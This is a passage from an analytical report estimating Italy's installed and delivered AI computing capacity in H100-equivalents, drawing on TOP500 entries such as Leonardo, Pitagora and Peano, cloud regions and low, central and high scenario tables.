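Leonardo belongs to the European programme EuroHPC and runs at CINECA, an Italian computing consortium owned mainly by universities. It uses a special version of Nvidia's A100, which the core count confirms. The special version counts as 124 cores, so a server with one 32-core processor and four of these chips has 528 cores. Dividing Leonardo's 1,824,768 cores by 528 gives exactly 3,456 servers, which hold 13,824 chips. The standard A100 counts as 108 cores, which would make 464 per server and give 3,932.7 servers, not a whole number.

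Nvidia rates the standard A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. If speed rises in proportion to the number of cores, the special version reaches about 358 trillion. That would give Leonardo a peak of 4.9 exaFLOP/s, or 5,000 H100-equivalents. Leonardo's Rpeak supports the higher chip speed, since it works out at 22.2 trillion FLOP/s per chip at 64 bits, compared with 19.5 trillion for the standard chip. The low case uses the standard chip's speed, which gives 4,400 H100-equivalents.

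Two additions to Leonardo are harder to count:

- EuroHPC planned an upgrade called LISA, with newer AI chips. Leonardo's Linpack score has not changed, so the list can't show whether LISA is running. The central case allows 1,000 H100-equivalents for it and the high case 2,000. Both numbers are guesses.
- In June 2025 Il Sole 24 Ore reported that a new machine for the Bologna "AI Factory", a European centre for AI users, would be 40 times more powerful than Leonardo. The estimate leaves it out as a planned system.

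The "40 times" claim is hard to interpret because it doesn't specify a numerical precision. Forty times Leonardo's Linpack score would be 9.6 exaFLOP/s, more than four times the score of the world's top-ranked machine. Forty times its 16-bit peak would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $3.5 billion at the price of the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case. The claim more likely compares the new machine's speed at low precision with Leonardo's at 64 bits. In that case, the new machine would have about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the low precision is 16 bits, or 5,000 if it is 8.

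All of Leonardo counts towards Italy by location, but EuroHPC paid for about half of the machine and assigns about half of its time to users from across Europe. A research ministry measuring what its own researchers can rely on should count about 2,500 H100-equivalents, then add any time that Italians win on EuroHPC machines in other countries. The estimate assumes that 20% to 60% of Leonardo's hours go to AI, with a central value of 40%. This range is again based on LUMI, adjusted for idle hours.

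### Smaller machines on the list

At least five smaller Italian entries have AI chips. The table gives the chip counts that their cores imply.

| Machine | Owner or operator | Linpack (petaFLOP/s) | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitagora | CINECA | 27.9 | 672 H100 | 670 |
| Davinci2 | Leonardo SpA, a defence company | 14.2 | 304 H200 | 300 |
| NeXXt AI Factory | Fastweb, a telecoms company | 7.8–14.2 | About 250, if H100s | 250 |
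| Peano | Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence | 4.5 | 64 H200 and 80 B200 | 250 |
| INFN-CNAF's machine | Italy's nuclear physics institute | 2.9 | 80 H100 | 80 |

Fastweb's score is a range because in November 2025 Il Sole 24 Ore gave only Fastweb's rank among Italian machines, between Davinci2 and the part of Leonardo without AI chips. Fastweb would have between 170 and 365 chips if each ran Linpack as fast as the H100s and H200s in other Italian and American machines.

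Peano mixes two kinds of server, so dividing its total cores by the cores in one server doesn't work. TOP500's *Peano* lists 23,776 cores. A server with two 64-core processors and four H200s has 656 cores, and one with two 72-core processors and eight B200s has 1,328. The only combination that adds up to the total is 16 of the first kind and 10 of the second. This result depends on the guessed layout being right, but a wrong guess would probably not give whole numbers. For example, no combination fits with eight H200s in each server of the first kind.

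Two figures in the TOP500 entry for the physics institute's machine are consistent with 80 H100s. Twenty servers, each with two 96-core processors and four H100s, give the listed 14,400 cores. Eighty H100s at 67 trillion FLOP/s each give 5.36 petaFLOP/s, the listed Rpeak.

Linpack is a poor guide to AI capacity among these small machines too. TOP500 lists a machine at the research agency ENEA with a Linpack score of 5.43 petaFLOP/s, higher than Peano's, but it uses only ordinary processors. By this count, Peano has the AI capacity of about 250 H100s and ENEA's machine has none.

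Although Pitagora has the most AI chips of the five, it may be used the least for AI. CINECA's *Pitagora* describes it as fully dedicated to the European fusion research community. Its H100s count toward installed capacity, and a ministry could in principle reassign them, but a start-up looking for computing time can't use them.

The five machines add up to about 1,600 H100-equivalents. The high case is 3,000 because the remaining small entries, whose chips are unknown, may also contain H100s. HPC5, an older Eni machine with 7,280 V100s, would add another 900 if it were still running, but it probably isn't. Ripoli describes Eni's data centre as housing two supercomputers, HPC6 and HPC7. The number of Italian systems also stayed at 18 in June 2026 although HPC7 and Peano were new, so two older machines left the list. These may well have been HPC5 and its predecessor, HPC4.

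### Cloud regions and unlisted clusters

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have four cloud regions in Italy between them, three around Milan and one in Turin. None of the companies publishes how many chips it has there. Italian companies may also run clusters that they have never submitted to the Top500.

No chip count is available for this part of the estimate, so it relies on plausible bounds. The low case assumes 1,000 H100-equivalents in each of the four regions and negligible capacity in unlisted private clusters. The regional figure is low for a large cloud company but possible, since cloud experts have said that supply in some regions outside the United States is very small.

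The high case works down from the world total. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 33 million H100-equivalents were in use in September 2026. The EU had about 4.6% of the performance in the cluster data from Pilz and colleagues, and Italy has about 12% of the EU's economic output:

33 million × 0.046 × 0.12 ≈ 182,000

Subtracting about 30,000 for the listed machines leaves roughly 150,000. Italy may well have less than its share of the EU's economy suggests, because its electricity is expensive and cloud companies tend to put their largest clusters where power is cheap and plentiful. The calculation also relies on a European share from March 2025.

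The low and high cases differ by a factor of almost 40, so the high case would dominate an ordinary average. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is a better central value. It comes to about 25,000, roughly six times the low case and a sixth of the high one. If all of this capacity were Nvidia's newest hardware, as at Colossus 2, its servers and networks would need only about 21 megawatts. One medium-sized data centre could supply that, so 25,000 is not unreasonably high.

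### Low, central and high totals

The first table adds up installed AI capacity in H100-equivalents.

| Hardware | Low | Central | High | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC7 | 13,600 | 13,600 | 13,600 | Chip count and speed known |
| HPC6 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 5,300 | Servers left out of the Linpack run |
| Leonardo | 4,400 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Speed of its special A100s |
| Leonardo's upgrade | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Unknown; guesses |
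| HPC5 | 0 | 0 | 900 | May have closed |
| Smaller listed machines | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,000 | Fastweb's size and unidentified chips |
| Cloud regions and unlisted clusters | 4,000 | 25,000 | 150,000 | Unknown; limits only |
| **Total** | **28,700** | **51,400** | **179,800** | |

At 16-bit precision, the totals are 28, 51 and 178 exaFLOP/s. The listed machines account for 24,700 to 29,800 H100-equivalents, a range of about 20%. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the cloud row.

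The second table estimates the AI work delivered, as the number of H100s that would do the same work running AI at full speed all year. For Eni and the other listed machines, the fraction of peak delivered is the AI share multiplied by a utilisation of 30%, 40% or 50%. For cloud and private chips, it comes from the earlier figures for companies' AI servers, which were 8% if the servers only run finished models, 32% if they only train models, and 13% for a typical mixture.

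| Hardware | Fraction of peak delivered (low, central, high) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eni's machines | 1.5%, 6%, 20% | 280 | 1,130 | 3,960 |
| Leonardo and smaller listed machines | 6%, 16%, 30% | 350 | 1,220 | 3,000 |
| Cloud regions and unlisted clusters | 8%, 13%, 32% | 320 | 3,250 | 48,000 |
| **Total** | | **950** | **5,600** | **55,000** |

The central total is about 5.5 exaFLOP/s, or 11% of installed capacity. Eni has 37% of the installed capacity in the central case but does only 20% of the AI work. A government that counted Eni's chips as available for AI would misjudge how much compute Italian developers have.

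The low and high columns assume that every term is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely, so they should be read as outer limits and not as a confidence interval. For simplicity, the estimate also applies Leonardo's AI share to the smaller listed machines, although Pitagora's is probably close to zero and Peano's close to 100%.

### What would narrow the range

An independent total for Italy would be the best test of these figures, but the obvious sources don't include one. The downloadable data from *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) was last updated in September 2025, before Eni launched HPC7, so adding up the Italian rows would miss the country's largest known machine.

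The dataset's coverage rate of 10–20% gives a rough check on the estimate for Italy. HPC6 and Leonardo, both running in March 2025, together had about 10,200 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 5 to 10 gives a national total of 51,000 to 102,000. The central estimate of 51,400 is at the bottom of that range even though it is for a date 21 months later, so it may be too low. But this is weak evidence, because the multiplier is unreliable for a country with only a few large known machines.

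Epoch AI's tool based on customs records could provide a better check, but it is hard to apply to Italy. Servers bound for Italy often enter the EU through another member state, so Italian records of imports from Taiwan would miss them unless the estimator also tracked trade within the EU.

Knowing the number of AI chips in Italy's cloud regions would improve this estimate most. With everything else at its central value, varying the cloud row alone gives an installed total between 30,400 and 176,400. Varying all the other rows instead gives a range of only 49,700 to 54,800. The cloud row also has the largest effect on the AI work delivered. That total ranges from about 2,900 to 21,900 when only the cloud chip count changes, compared with about 4,800 to 7,500 when only Eni's AI share changes.

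The three cloud companies could resolve most of this uncertainty by each disclosing one number. If they refused, grid connection records would help. With the newest Nvidia chips, the 150,000 H100-equivalents in the high case would need about 127 megawatts of IT power. Terna, Italy's grid operator, and the local electricity distributors could check whether the data centres' connections are large enough for that.

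For a ministry interested only in the listed machines, the most useful figure would be the share of Eni's computing used for AI. The listed machines do as much AI work as about 2,350 H100s in the central case, and between 1,600 and 4,200 if Eni's share varies from 5% to 40%. Eni could calculate its share from its own job records, starting with the hours it has rented to outside AI customers since July.
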